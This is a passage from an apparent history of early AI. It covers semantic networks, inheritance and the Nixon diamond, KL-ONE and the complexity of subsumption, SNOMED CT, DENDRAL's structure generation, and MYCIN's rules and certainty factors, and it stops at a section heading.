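Baylor University's *Lab 8. Semantic Memory and Lexical Decisions* describes how the two researchers tested this in their 1969 study. People read short sentences and pressed one button for true and another for false. Some sentences were about properties and others about categories.

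| Links to climb | Sentence about a property | Sentence about a category |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A canary can sing | A canary is a canary |
| 1 | A canary can fly | A canary is a bird |
| 2 | A canary has skin | A canary is an animal |

Each further level added about 75 milliseconds for both types of sentence. The theory covered only true sentences, because people can reject a false one in too many ways. Someone who reads that a shark plays basketball might reject it because sharks have no arms or because the sea has no basketball courts.

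Other researchers soon found a different explanation for the result. People associate canaries with singing much more readily than with skin, so the sentences that required following more links also described less familiar connections. Carol Conrad separated the two factors in 1972. She had people describe the concepts, counted how often they mentioned each property, and found that this frequency predicted reaction times better than the number of levels did.

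In 1973 Lance Rips, Edward Shoben and Edward Smith reported that people took longer to confirm that a familiar animal such as a dog is a mammal than that it is an animal, even though "mammal" lies between the two in the hierarchy. Cedrus, which makes software for psychology experiments, points out in a summary of their study that even the original delays could be explained without a network. If people searched through sets of things, they would also take longer over animals than over birds, because the set of animals is larger.

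Smith, Shoben and Rips then proposed that people compare the features of two concepts instead of following links. This would explain why people accept a robin as a bird faster than a penguin, since a robin shares more features with typical birds. The strict tree does not explain this difference, because robins and penguins are both one link below "bird".

*A Spreading-Activation Theory of Semantic Processing* (Collins and Loftus, 1975) describes Quillian's original theory as a design for building human memory into a computer, and adds assumptions that allow it to explain experimental data, including these findings. Langston's summary in *Cognitive Psychology, Notes 8* says that links in the revised theory have different lengths, with short ones between closely related concepts, and that activation weakens and slows as it spreads. Langston also gives the main objection, that making a model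 more powerful reduces its ability to predict. If researchers can choose the length of a link after seeing the reaction times, the theory can accommodate almost any result.

The dispute lasted so long partly because nobody could control what people already knew about canaries and dogs. In *Semantic Memory Redux*, Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic avoided this problem by teaching people new hierarchies. Their first three experiments used coloured shapes, invented families of bugs, and a tree of unfamiliar categories, and none produced the pattern that the 1969 theory predicts. The fourth, in which people memorised pairs of invented category names, did. Murphy and colleagues concluded that people can store a hierarchy and reason their way up it, but find this difficult and avoid it whenever they can.

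They still think people make this type of inference when they have no other information. People told that a friend has a "muffelet", a kind of dog, will assume that it has four legs and probably barks. But in human categorisation, subcategories don't always inherit properties or membership from the categories above them. Hampton found in 1982 that people may agree that car seats are chairs and that chairs are furniture, yet deny that car seats are furniture.

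These findings matter for how well an untrained user will predict the program, but not for what the program concludes from the tree, since it follows the links whether or not people do. Someone who judges by resemblance will expect the program to be more certain about robins than about penguins, whereas a plain inheritance procedure treats every bird alike.

### What a link means

Readers of the canary network all roughly agree on what "is a kind of" and "can" mean. In *What's in a Link*, Woods (1975) warned against relying on this agreement. Woods worked at Bolt Beranek and Newman, the research firm that had published Quillian's report, and thought the approach had real value, but he wrote that there was "currently no 'theory' of semantic networks".

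One of his examples is a node with two links, one to "telephone" as its larger class and one to "black" as a modifier. The node may stand for the idea of a black telephone, or for the statement that all telephones are black, or that only some are. A program that is given a new telephone can infer that it is black only if the node means that all telephones are. The network looks the same in each case, so nobody can predict whether a program will make this inference without knowing how it interprets the links.

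Even a link as simple as HEIGHT can be ambiguous. If it leads from John to "6 feet", it seems to give the value of John's height. But a user who wants to record that John is taller than 6 feet may put "greater than 6 feet" at the end of the link, which then gives a condition that the value must meet. To record that John is taller than Sue, the network needs nodes for John's height and Sue's height, with a relation between them. Many designers also used the same type of link for verbs, with HIT leading from John to Mary. A procedure that reads the HEIGHT link as "the height of John is 6 feet" would have to read the HIT link as "the hit of John is Mary", which is meaningless.

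Woods distinguished between assertional links, which state a fact about things that already have a meaning, and structural links, which say what a node stands for. A HIT link between John and Mary is assertional. To represent John selling Mary a book, a designer might create a node for the sale and link it to John as seller, Mary as recipient and the book as the thing sold. These links are structural because the node would have no meaning without them.

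Networks that did not represent this distinction could lose information. Some designers represented "The dog that bit the man had rabies" as two facts that share a node for the dog. "The dog that had rabies bit the man" produces the same network, although the first sentence identifies the dog by the bite and the second by the rabies.

Woods also discussed Robert Lindsay's program about family relationships. It stored each family as a couple and their children, and found a person's uncles by looking for brothers of the mother or father. This was compact, but the program had no good way to record that Harry is John's uncle if the input did not specify which of John's parents was Harry's sibling. Woods concluded that a network has to store some such facts directly and derive others, so it cannot reduce everything to one minimal form.

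Other researchers had similar complaints. Schubert (1976), in *Extending the Expressive Power of Semantic Networks*, found that people had used networks in such "informal and disparate ways" that no precise definition could cover them all. The "is-a" link, on which inheritance depends, was also ambiguous. Brachman (1983), in *What Is-a Is and Isn't*, catalogued its common interpretations and showed that it had different meanings in systems that looked very similar.

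Is-a links in a semantic network can represent different relations. "A canary is a bird" means that every member of one class belongs to another, while "Tweety is a canary" means that an individual belongs to a class. A program that treats these as the same relation can wrongly infer from "Tweety is a canary" and "the canary is a species" that Tweety is a species. Other is-a links describe what is typical of a class, or form part of a definition, as in "a triangle is a polygon with three sides". Brachman proposed breaking is-a into its component meanings and building representation languages out of those.

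Another way to fix the meaning of a network is to translate it into logic. The first canary link then becomes "for every x, if x is a canary, x is a bird". Israel (1983), in *Interpreting Network Formalisms*, quotes Raymond Reiter and Giovanni Criscuolo as saying it was by then "a truism" in AI that networks are logical formulas in another notation. Israel still thought it worth working out the meaning of two kinds of network, one based on inheritance and one without it. Until someone has done this for a given network, it makes no sense to ask whether its inferences are sound, because its premises have no definite content.

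The problem also affects tables with columns and the classes of object-oriented programming, as Woods pointed out in *Meaning and Links*, a later look back at his 1975 paper.

### Penguins and the Nixon diamond

Penguins are birds, but they cannot fly. The usual solution is to store "cannot fly" with the penguin and have the program stop at the first relevant fact it finds as it searches up the hierarchy. A penguin then inherits wings and feathers from "bird" and skin from "animal", but not the ability to fly.

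Allowing exceptions changes what the general fact means. In ordinary logic, "every bird can fly", "every penguin is a bird" and "no penguin can fly" cannot all be true if any penguins exist. The fact stored with "bird" therefore has to mean that birds can fly unless more specific information contradicts it. Researchers call this kind of reasoning non-monotonic, because new information can remove an earlier conclusion. If a program is given only the fact that Pip is a bird, it infers that Pip can fly. When the fact that Pip is a penguin is added, the program withdraws that conclusion. To predict its answer, a person has to know all the relevant facts in the network and which ones are missing.

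Stopping at the nearest fact works well in a tree, but it can fail when a concept has more than one link upward. Suppose Pip is an emperor penguin, emperor penguins are penguins, and penguins are birds. The path from Pip to "cannot fly" has three links (Pip to emperor penguin, emperor penguin to penguin, penguin to "cannot fly") and the path to "can fly" has four, so the program correctly infers that Pip cannot fly. Now suppose somebody adds a direct link from Pip to bird. The link records a true fact that the network already implied, but it creates a two-link path to "can fly", so the program infers that Pip can fly.

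In the 1980s David Touretzky proposed resolving conflicts between facts by comparing concepts instead of counting links. Since penguins are a subclass of birds, facts about penguins take priority over facts about birds, however many shortcut links the network contains.

Preferring the more specific class does not resolve a conflict when neither class contains the other. The standard example is the Nixon diamond, named after Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. In the network, Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans typically are not. Nixon therefore inherits opposite conclusions about whether he is a pacifist, and the rule doesn't settle which one to accept because neither class is a subclass of the other.

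Reasonable procedures give different answers:

| Procedure | Is Nixon a pacifist? |
|---|---|
| Follow the first path found | Yes or no, depending on the order in which someone entered the links |
| Accept one consistent set of conclusions (a "credulous" procedure) | Yes in one set, no in the other |
| Accept only what no equally good path contradicts (a "sceptical" procedure) | No conclusion |

Sceptical procedures seem safest, but they can disagree with each other too. Suppose pacifists typically oppose military parades and Republicans typically do not. One sceptical procedure drops the argument from pacifism because it never established that Nixon is a pacifist, and concludes from his being a Republican that he does not oppose parades. Another leaves the question open because he might still be a pacifist. In 1987 Touretzky, John Horty and Richmond Thomason surveyed disagreements of this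 type in the paper *A Clash of Intuitions*.

Each procedure that fixes how it chooses is predictable on its own, and someone who knows which one a program uses can work out its answer with a pencil. The network alone doesn't settle the matter, and neither does common sense, since people don't agree on what the answer should be. (Cyc, a much larger system, later handled such conflicts by weighing arguments for and against a conclusion.)

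### Definitions and subsumption

Brachman argued in 1985 that if a program can override any property, it has difficulty using properties to recognise things. A triangle has three sides by definition. If the program treats three sides as only typical of triangles, then a polygon with three sides might not be a triangle, and a triangle might have four. His argument was a reason to keep definitions separate from facts that are only usually true.

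KL-ONE, which Brachman began in the late 1970s, organises concepts by their definitions. A designer defines each concept by the conditions that something must meet to belong to it, and a program called a classifier places the concept in the hierarchy by testing for subsumption. One concept subsumes another if anything that meets the second definition must also meet the first, whatever the facts about the world.

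Consider three definitions:

- A woman is a person who is female.
- A parent is a person who has at least one child.
- A mother is a woman who has at least one child.

To test whether "parent" subsumes "mother", the classifier first replaces "woman" with its definition. A mother is then a person who is female and has at least one child. This includes both conditions in the definition of "parent", being a person and having at least one child, so every mother is a parent. The reverse test fails because the definition of "parent" doesn't require being female.

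The link from "mother" to "parent" follows from the definitions, so nobody had to enter it. In the family program described earlier, the two words were unrelated symbols until somebody added a rule to connect them. If someone adds a concept such as "mother all of whose children are doctors", the classifier will put it in the right place too. The designers have to get the content of each definition right.

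Inheritance under these definitions has no exceptions, so the problem of conflicting paths does not arise in the same form. Definitions can still contradict each other, but the classifier can then detect that nothing could meet them. This also means that a KL-ONE definition cannot include "birds typically fly".

*Overview of KL-ONE* lists the system's uses in understanding and generating language, retrieving information, configuring computers and handling office procedures. The approach also led to a family of successors. In *Living with CLASSIC*, Brachman, McGuinness and colleagues (1991) describe CLASSIC, a successor from AT&T Bell Laboratories that concentrates on structured concepts, their taxonomies and individual instances. Its key inferences are subsumption and classification. Weida (1991), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning with Definitional Taxonomies*, places the whole family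 in the tradition of semantic networks and frames (records with slots for a thing's properties). Members of the family are now called description logics.

### A small addition that makes subsumption hard

Giving each link a precise meaning determines which answers are correct, but a program may still be unable to find them in a reasonable time. In 1984 Brachman and Hector Levesque showed that the time needed can depend sharply on the language used to write the definitions.

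They compared two small languages. The first lets a designer join conditions with "and", require that someone has at least one child (or friend, or pet), and require that all of someone's children belong to a given class. In this language, the time needed to test subsumption grows at most with the square of the length of the definitions. The second language adds only the ability to restrict a relation, as in "child who is a doctor" rather than "child". This makes subsumption intractable. Every known procedure that always gives the right answer can take time that grows exponentially with the length of the definitions.

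The following definition shows where the difficulty comes from. Take a person who meets two conditions:

1. All their children who have at least one pet are doctors.
2. All their children whose pets are all cats are doctors.

All of this person's children are therefore doctors. A child with a pet is a doctor by the first condition. If a child has no pets, "all their pets are cats" is trivially true because none of their pets is not a cat, so the child is a doctor by the second condition.

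Neither condition is enough on its own, so the classifier can no longer check conditions one at a time, as it did for mothers and parents. It has to consider children with pets and children without pets separately. A definition that requires 20 independent divisions of this type has 2^20 combinations, or more than a million, and each further division doubles the number. Many definitions people write in practice may be easy, but the designer cannot guarantee a quick answer for all of them.

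KL-ONE itself had still more expressive features. In 1989 Manfred Schmidt-Schauss proved that subsumption in KL-ONE is undecidable, so no program can give the correct answer in every case. Designers therefore had to choose between restricting the language, accepting that some questions may take too long, and using a faster procedure that misses some subsumptions.

### Classifying medical terms

SNOMED CT, a medical terminology used in electronic health records, uses the first option. It has more than 350,000 concepts, and its editors define many of them in a simple description logic from the EL family. These languages allow "and" and "has at least one" but leave out "all of whose", so nobody can write the two conditions about pets, and the classifier never has to split a problem into cases in that way. Classification time in EL grows only polynomially with the size of the terminology, and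 current programs can classify all of SNOMED CT within seconds on an ordinary computer.

In simplified form, the editors might define viral pneumonia as pneumonia caused by a virus, and influenzal pneumonia as pneumonia caused by the influenza virus. Since the terminology also records that the influenza virus is a virus, the classifier places influenzal pneumonia under viral pneumonia. A search of health records for viral pneumonia can then include patients whose doctors entered only influenzal pneumonia.

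A set of definitions this large can still have consequences that surprise the people who wrote it. In the 2000s Franz Baader and colleagues pointed out that in one version of SNOMED CT, the classifier had placed amputation of a finger under amputation of an arm. The inference was valid, but the definitions represented parts of the body incorrectly. Checking hundreds of thousands of definitions by hand to find the few responsible was impractical, so the researchers developed programs to identify them.

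## DENDRAL and the search for molecular structures

GPS and semantic networks were general-purpose designs. The builders of DENDRAL instead took on one narrow problem in chemistry, working out the structure of organic molecules, and gave their programs as much specialist knowledge of it as they could. DENDRAL was the name of both the set of programs and the Stanford project that produced them. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum had been looking for a problem he could use to study how scientists form hypotheses from data, and in 1965 the geneticist Joshua Lederberg suggested this one. Lederberg was involved in NASA's search for life on Mars and wanted a way to identify compounds that were not in any reference library.

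If the formula and the constraints were right, users of DENDRAL could know in advance that its candidates would include the correct structure. They could not know how many candidates it would generate or whether it would rank the correct one first.

### The task

A formula such as C4H8O gives the number of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen atoms in a molecule, but not how they connect. Chemists call different arrangements of the same atoms isomers, and isomers can have quite different properties. To find out which isomer a sample contains, chemists can use a mass spectrometer, which breaks up the molecules by bombarding them with electrons and sorts the charged fragments by mass. The resulting mass spectrum shows how abundant the fragments of each mass are.

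Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum (1969), in *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference*, described the problem as finding the most plausible structure for a given mass spectrum. It is easier to start from a known structure and predict its fragments from which bonds tend to break. But nobody can simply run that calculation backward, and several different breaks may contribute to the same peak.

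DENDRAL represented a molecule as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as links, and mostly ignored its three-dimensional shape. The main system, Heuristic DENDRAL, worked in three stages. It planned by deriving constraints from the data, generated every structure that met them, and tested each structure by predicting its spectrum.

### Planning: from fifteen structures to one

Carbon forms four bonds, oxygen two and hydrogen one. For C4H8O, these limits allow 15 structures without rings:

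| Type of structure | Number |
|---|---|
| Double bond between carbon and oxygen | 3 |
| Double bond between two carbons, oxygen linking two carbons | 4 |
| Double bond between two carbons, OH group on another carbon | 4 |
| Double bond between two carbons, OH group on one of them | 4 |

DENDRAL had a list of forbidden substructures, called BADLIST, which included groups of atoms too unstable to expect in a sample. An OH group on a double-bonded carbon was on this list, and excluding the structures that contain one leaves 11.

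Suppose the sample is 2-butanone, CH3–CO–CH2–CH3. The molecule tends to break on one side of the CO group or the other. Carbon weighs 12 units, oxygen 16 and hydrogen 1, so the whole molecule weighs 72. A break on one side leaves CH3–CO, which weighs 43, and a break on the other leaves CO–CH2–CH3, which weighs 57. Both fragments contain the CO group, which weighs 28, so together they weigh 28 more than the molecule (43 + 57 = 72 + 28). A planning rule can look for a pair of peaks with this sum and, if it finds one, require a CO group with the matching pieces on either side. Only one of the 11 structures has a CO group with one carbon on one side and two on the other. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1980) report in *Applications of Artificial Intelligence for Organic Chemistry* that DENDRAL generated only the correct structure for this compound.

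The number of isomers grows quickly with the size of the molecule. The same book gives counts for amines, a family of compounds that contain nitrogen. These are some of the results for amines whose carbons form a single straight chain:

| Carbon atoms | Possible structures | Left after using the mass spectrum | Left after also counting methyl groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 39 | 8 | 1 |
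| 8 | 211 | 39 | 1 |
| 11 | 3,057 | 507 | 1 |
| 17 | 830,219 | 124,906 | 1 |

A methyl group is a carbon with three hydrogens, as at the end of a chain. These amines have only one methyl group, and every branch in the chain would add another, so the methyl count rules out all the branched alternatives. The researchers obtained this count from a different instrument and entered it by hand. The number of possible isomers is hard to guess without a program, and professional chemists' estimates had often been ten times too low.

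### Generating every structure once

A generator that omits structures could miss the right answer, and one that repeats them wastes time and might never finish. Repeats are easy to produce because people can write the same molecule in several ways. For example, C–C–O and O–C–C are the same chain read from opposite ends. The first generator was based on a notation Lederberg had devised that gives each distinct arrangement one name.

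That generator could handle only molecules without rings. Rings made the problem much harder because a symmetrical molecule looks the same from many starting points. Mathematicians and programmers on the project eventually produced an algorithm for molecules with rings and proved that it generates every structure exactly once. In *DENDRAL*, a retrospective on the project they led, Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) point out that the proof covered only the algorithm. Nobody could prove that the program implemented it correctly, but in many cases its totals matched independent counts of the isomers.

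The program built around this algorithm was called CONGEN, for "constrained generation". Chemists used it interactively and supplied their own constraints. In one demonstration, the formula was C12H14O and the chemist knew the molecule contained a five-carbon ring with an oxygen attached and two pairs of double-bonded carbons. CONGEN treated the ring and each pair as single building blocks, which left three other carbons to place. It found 18 ways to put these pieces together. Expanding the ring into its atoms gave 29 structures, and expanding the pairs gave 47. At each step it discarded structures that broke other constraints, such as a ban on rings of three or four atoms.

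### Testing the candidates

DENDRAL could not use all its knowledge about spectra in planning, because some of it applies only to complete structures. The PREDICTOR program used production rules to work out what would happen to each candidate structure in the spectrometer. It started with the whole molecule on a list, applied every rule that fitted, and added the resulting fragments to the end of the list. It did the same with each fragment, then compared the predicted spectrum with the real one.

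One ranking method penalised a candidate if its predicted spectrum had significant peaks that were missing from the real one. Real peaks that the rules failed to predict carried no penalty, because the researchers had chosen rules that were generally reliable and did not expect them to explain everything.

### What the proof guaranteed

If the formula is correct and the molecule meets every constraint, the molecule must be among the structures DENDRAL generates. So if the correct structure is missing, the formula or the constraints must be wrong, or the program must have a bug. If DENDRAL generates the correct structure but ranks another one higher, the error is in the prediction or the scoring. The guarantee that the correct structure will be generated is much stronger than what the Logic Theorist or GPS could usually offer, since their heuristics might discard a step that a solution needed.

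The guarantee covers only molecules that DENDRAL's graphs can describe and whose formula is known. The formula often had to be inferred, because some compounds break up so completely that their mass spectrum has no peak for the whole molecule. The program MOLION estimated the molecule's mass. Across the ten families that Lindsay and colleagues list, its first five suggestions included the correct mass for 257 of 265 compounds. For the other eight, a chemist who relied on those suggestions would have searched among the isomers of the wrong formula.

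If a constraint is false, there may be no structure that meets all the constraints, in which case DENDRAL returns an empty list and the chemist knows that something is wrong. But if some incorrect structures meet them, the chemist gets a list that looks normal. BADLIST carries the same risk, because DENDRAL will never propose a molecule that contains a forbidden group, even if the sample contains one.

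The length of the list was also hard to predict, because the effect of adding a constraint depended on the other constraints. Users could interrupt CONGEN and ask how many structures remained, but the estimates were crude.

### Results for three families of compounds

In its first tests, on amino acids, DENDRAL needed only to assume that every bond breaks, one at a time. For threonine, this reduced 238 plausible structures to two, and the program ranked the correct one first. For leucine, 288 of 3,275 structures remained, and the correct one tied for second place.

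Carl Djerassi, a leading expert on mass spectrometry at Stanford, was intrigued but thought the theory shallow. He suggested trying ketones, the family that includes 2-butanone. Human specialists find these easy, but the program needed much more detailed rules. Once the researchers had added some of Djerassi's knowledge, DENDRAL ranked the correct structure first for ten of twelve ketones and tied for first for the other two. For the largest ones, with nine carbons, it reduced 1,936 possibilities to between four and seven.

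Estrogens are larger molecules with several rings. The researchers studied them before the general ring algorithm was ready, so the program took the skeleton that all estrogens share as given and worked out where to attach the remaining atoms. It began with strict standards of evidence and relaxed them until at least one structure fitted. These are the results for 45 standard samples:

| Outcome | Samples |
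|---|---|
| Only the correct structure | 27 |
| The correct structure and one to four others | 9 |
| Only incorrect structures | 6 |
| No structure | 1 |
| No verdict reported | 2 |

In five of the six cases where the program proposed only incorrect structures, it proposed just one, as it did in its 27 clear successes, so chemists could not have told these failures from the successes by the output alone. The method of relaxing the standards may have contributed to these errors, because the program stopped as soon as any structure fitted and might never reach the standard that would have allowed the correct one.

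The program could also analyse mixtures of estrogens without separating them first. Tracking every possible fragment of every component was too much work to do thoroughly by hand. In some mixtures, the program proposed minor components that conventional analysis had not reported.

### Who used DENDRAL

The Stanford group applied CONGEN to a few dozen problems, including insect secretions, compounds from marine organisms and the body fluids of patients with suspected metabolic disorders. In 1980 Lindsay and colleagues wrote that chemists around the world were using it. Neil Gray, who had worked on the project, disputed such claims in *Dendral and Meta-Dendral* (1987). An attempt to measure chemists' use of CONGEN had found only about eight applications that cited it. Gray's explanation was that most chemists rarely need to work out a complete structure from scratch, and that those who do are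 unlikely to hand over the most enjoyable part of their work.

In an email to Feigenbaum and Lederberg, Buchanan (1987) complained that Gray's conclusions were full of "half-truths and innuendos", and Buchanan and Lederberg (1988) published a reply, *On Gray's Interpretation of the Dendral Project and Programs*. But the project's leaders later came close to agreeing with Gray about how much DENDRAL was used. Lindsay and colleagues wrote in 1993 that it had had little impact on organic chemistry and that only a few laboratories had used the whole system. They thought it was most helpful when it produced roughly a dozen to a hundred candidates. With fewer, the chemist could probably have managed alone, and with a thousand or more, the problem was still largely unsolved.

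They also suggested using DENDRAL to check published results, a job that suits a complete generator. In an informal study of about a dozen papers, it often found other structures that met the published constraints, but further experiments showed that the chemist's original structure was correct in all but one case. The chemists had probably relied on knowledge they had not written down, so DENDRAL was better at finding gaps in their stated arguments than errors in their conclusions.

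### Meta-DENDRAL: deriving the rules from data

Getting rules from experts was slow, so a second system, Meta-DENDRAL, derived them from molecules whose structures and spectra were known. It first worked out which breaks in each molecule could explain the peaks in its spectrum. It then searched for rough rules linking a feature of the molecule to a type of break. To refine a rule, it added a condition if this removed false predictions without losing correct ones, and dropped a condition if this caused no new false predictions. It also merged rules that explained the same peaks.

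Meta-DENDRAL produced production rules that a chemist could read. One rule for simple amines was that the molecule breaks at the carbon–carbon bond nearest the nitrogen. The program learned from data, but it expressed what it learned as symbolic rules, in a vocabulary that people had chosen, rather than as fitted parameters. A chemist could apply the rules by hand to a molecule that was not in the data.

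Lindsay and colleagues measured how much of the total signal in the spectra the rules explained:

| Family | Molecules in the data | Rules | Share of signal explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple amines | 11 | 5 | 84% |
| Estrogens | 10 | 8 | over 40% |
| Ketoandrostanes with two keto groups | 9 | 8 | 33% |
| Ketoandrostanes with three keto groups | 8 | 10 | 60% |

Ketoandrostanes are steroids that contain a keto group, which is a carbon with a double bond to oxygen. Chemists already knew the amine rules and five of the estrogen rules, but nobody had published rules for the ketoandrostanes as a class.

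The researchers then tested whether the rules could pick out the correct structure. For nine ketoandrostanes with two keto groups, they ranked all 55 possible structures by how well their predicted spectra matched the real one. The correct structure came first in three cases and between third and sixteenth in the other six. With three keto groups there were 165 possible structures, and in eight cases the correct one came between third and twentieth. With only one keto group, the rules did badly, and the correct structure sometimes came last. The two larger tests used as many molecules as the rules had been derived from, and probably the same ones, so they are weak evidence about how well the rules generalise to new compounds.

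Gray argued that the selection method caused the poor discrimination, because it favoured breaks that occur in most members of a family, and these are the least useful for telling the members apart. He also denied that Meta-DENDRAL had produced any new knowledge. That seems too strong for the ketoandrostanes, but a new summary of how a family breaks up is a modest discovery if chemists cannot use it to identify anything.

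### Knowledge or search?

Feigenbaum concluded from DENDRAL that a program performs well mainly because of its specific knowledge, and that a simple method of reasoning is enough once it has that knowledge. He first argued this in 1968, when many researchers were still looking for general methods like those of GPS. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) described a new occupation, that of the knowledge engineer, who applies AI methods to problems that require expert knowledge.

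The ketone results support him, since DENDRAL's general assumption about breaking bonds was not enough for ketones and it needed Djerassi's more specific knowledge. The researchers also tried something close to means–ends analysis, comparing the predicted spectrum with the real one and looking for changes to the structure that would reduce the difference. This failed because a small change in a molecule can change its spectrum completely, so they could not find operators that reliably removed a particular difference.

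However, the rules from experts worked only alongside the generator, which Lindsay and colleagues called indispensable. They also noted that most problems have no such generator and that inventing one can take considerable effort. Gray thought that the structure generators were the most useful DENDRAL programs for chemists and that they contained essentially no AI. The amine results also show the limits of the expert rules. For the amine with 17 carbons, the rules for reading the mass spectrum left about one structure in seven, or 124,906 candidates, and another measurement was needed to reduce these to one.

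Lindsay and colleagues replied, in effect, that the generator is itself specialised knowledge, because somebody designed it for chemical graphs. Their reply is fair, and it preserves Feigenbaum's claim against general problem solvers. But it also changes the claim's practical implications, because the knowledge that made DENDRAL's coverage predictable was a mathematical result about graphs, which interviewing chemists would not have produced. The experts' rules made the list of candidate structures short enough to use, but they were also where most errors could enter.

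The medical program MYCIN, DENDRAL's successor, was a test of how far such rules could go without a generator. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the final chapter of the book on MYCIN, explains that the program chose its hypotheses from a fixed list of 120 organisms, so it did not need to construct them.

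## MYCIN and medical diagnosis by rules

MYCIN advised physicians on which antibiotics to give a patient with a serious infection. Edward Shortliffe built it at Stanford with Bruce Buchanan and the physicians Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline. It first covered bacteremia, an infection of the blood, and later meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. In the first day or two of a severe infection, the laboratory often has not identified the organism yet, so the physician must choose drugs that work against the most likely and most dangerous organisms. Unlike DENDRAL, MYCIN relied almost entirely on experts' rules, about 200 of them in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978.

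Within its field, MYCIN gave advice about as good as specialists' advice, and a user could trace any conclusion back to the rules behind it. Predicting how the rules would behave in combination was much harder, even for the people who wrote them.

### One rule and a short consultation

Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, print a rule called RULE037. In slightly plainer English, it applies if:

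1. the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test),
2. it is shaped like a rod,
3. it is facultative, meaning that it can live with or without oxygen, and
4. the patient did not acquire the infection in hospital.

MYCIN then assigns a strength of 0.8 to the conclusion that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*, and 0.1 to the conclusion that it is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

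MYCIN used such rules by backward chaining. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, explains that every consultation was an attempt to apply one "goal rule": if an organism requires treatment, list the drugs that might work against it and choose the best. To find out whether the goal rule applied, MYCIN had to settle a series of smaller questions:

- Does an organism require treatment? It does if it is associated with significant disease.
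- Is this organism significant? It probably is if it came from a part of the body that is normally sterile.
- Where did the sample come from? No rule can work this out, so MYCIN asks the physician.
- What is the organism? If the laboratory doesn't know yet, one rule can suggest an identity from the organism's family.
- Which family does it belong to? RULE037 can help, but it needs the four facts listed above.

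MYCIN asked the physician for laboratory results and used its rules to infer them only if the answer was "unknown". For matters of judgement, such as whether an earlier drug had been effective, it tried its rules first.

In the consultation that Scott and colleagues reproduce, MYCIN's fifteenth question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. When the physician typed WHY, MYCIN displayed RULE037, listing three conditions as already established and the fourth as the one it was asking about. A second WHY brought up the rule that needed the organism's family to identify the organism. The physician then typed HOW to see how MYCIN had inferred that the organism was facultative. MYCIN showed that another rule had given this a strength of 0.8, against 0.2 for anaerobic (living without oxygen). When the physician asked about the gram stain in the same way, MYCIN showed that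 the physician had supplied it in answer to question 11.

MYCIN could explain its questions and conclusions because it recorded every goal it pursued, every rule it tried and whether the rule succeeded. The explanations came from this record, so they showed the steps that had actually led to each question or conclusion.

MYCIN's explanation feature began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the current rule in LISP, and the team realised that physicians would find an English version useful. Randall Davis later extended it into WHY and HOW. The same chapter describes the feature's weaknesses. MYCIN could display a rule but contained no information about the medical mechanism that made the rule true. It also treated each question separately from earlier ones, and some simple questions could mean four or five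 different things depending on what the user already knew.

A tutoring program called GUIDON exposed the first weakness. Its builders found that rules good enough to treat patients were not good enough to teach students, contrary to what they had assumed. *Major Lessons from This Work* compares MYCIN's rules to compiled code. If A leads to B through two intermediate steps that nobody measures in practice, the rule may link A directly to B. This works for treatment but leaves students with a scattered collection of associations.

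Someone who read the rules could still predict much of MYCIN's behaviour. It tried every rule relevant to a question instead of stopping at the first success, and Shortliffe reports that the order of the rules did not affect its advice. The order of the conditions within a rule did affect the consultation, because MYCIN abandoned a rule at the first condition that failed, without asking about the rest. A reader also needed the current version of the rules. In his own account, Shortliffe prints a version of RULE037 that requires an aerobic organism and does not mention hospitals.

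### How MYCIN combined evidence

Cohen and Axline used phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to" when they explained their reasoning. The team therefore gave most rules a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 that shows how much the rule's conditions increase or reduce belief in its conclusion. A factor of 1 means the conditions prove the conclusion, and −1 means they disprove it.

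Several rules can bear on the same conclusion. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* gives the formulas that MYCIN used from about 1977 to combine two factors, X and Y:

| Factors | Combined factor |
|---|---|
| Both positive | X + Y − XY |
| Both negative | X + Y + XY |
| One positive, one negative | (X + Y) / (1 − the smaller of the two, ignoring signs) |

If one rule supports *Streptococcus* with a certainty factor of 0.6 and another with 0.5, the combined factor is 0.6 + 0.5 − (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.8. The first rule leaves the factor 0.4 short of certainty (1.0), and the second adds half of that 0.4.

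A rule's conditions may be uncertain. MYCIN took the certainty of the weakest condition and multiplied it by the rule's factor. In the consultation above, it assigned a certainty of 0.8 to the organism being facultative. If the other three conditions were certain, RULE037 would support the Enterobacteriaceae with a factor of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

MYCIN ignored a rule if the certainty of any of its conditions was 0.2 or less. The certainty that the organism was anaerobic was exactly 0.2, so MYCIN would have ignored a rule that required an anaerobic organism. The threshold was a practical measure that kept MYCIN from asking many questions to follow up very weak evidence.

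These calculations are easy to do by hand, but some of their consequences are hard to see from the individual rules. Two rules that each support an organism with a factor of 0.1 give a combined factor of 0.19, which is below the threshold. A third such rule raises it to 0.27, which is enough for the organism to count.

Rewriting a rule in a logically equivalent form could also change the result. Suppose each of three findings, A, B and C, supports a diagnosis with a factor of 0.5, and a patient has all three. A single rule with the condition "A or B or C" gives 0.5, because MYCIN took the strongest of the alternatives. Three separate rules give 0.875. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* acknowledges this discrepancy and says the team never fixed it because no clear need arose.

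MYCIN's builders did not foresee one effect of its original method for combining evidence. The method totalled the evidence for and against a conclusion separately, then subtracted the total against from the total in favour. Eight or nine favourable rules could bring the total in favour to 0.999, but a single unfavourable rule with a factor of 0.8 then reduced the result to 0.199. This was just below the threshold, so MYCIN discarded a conclusion that nearly all the evidence supported. The method occasionally led to wrong inferences, so Bill van Melle replaced it with the formula for mixed signs in the table, which gives more than 0.99 for the same evidence.

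In emails from February 1976, members of the team argued about whether people could still write rules independently. The physician Victor Yu was giving many of the meningitis rules small factors, such as 0.05 or 0.1, and relying on several to add up. William Clancey objected that a combination of such rules might cross the threshold even when the findings made no sense together. Jan Aikins doubted that a doctor in Boston could add a rule without harming the system. Carli Scott defended Yu's approach, reporting that Yu had tested his scale and that he responded to wrong answers from MYCIN by looking for missing knowledge instead of adjusting the numbers.

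### From the bacteremia studies to a blinded trial

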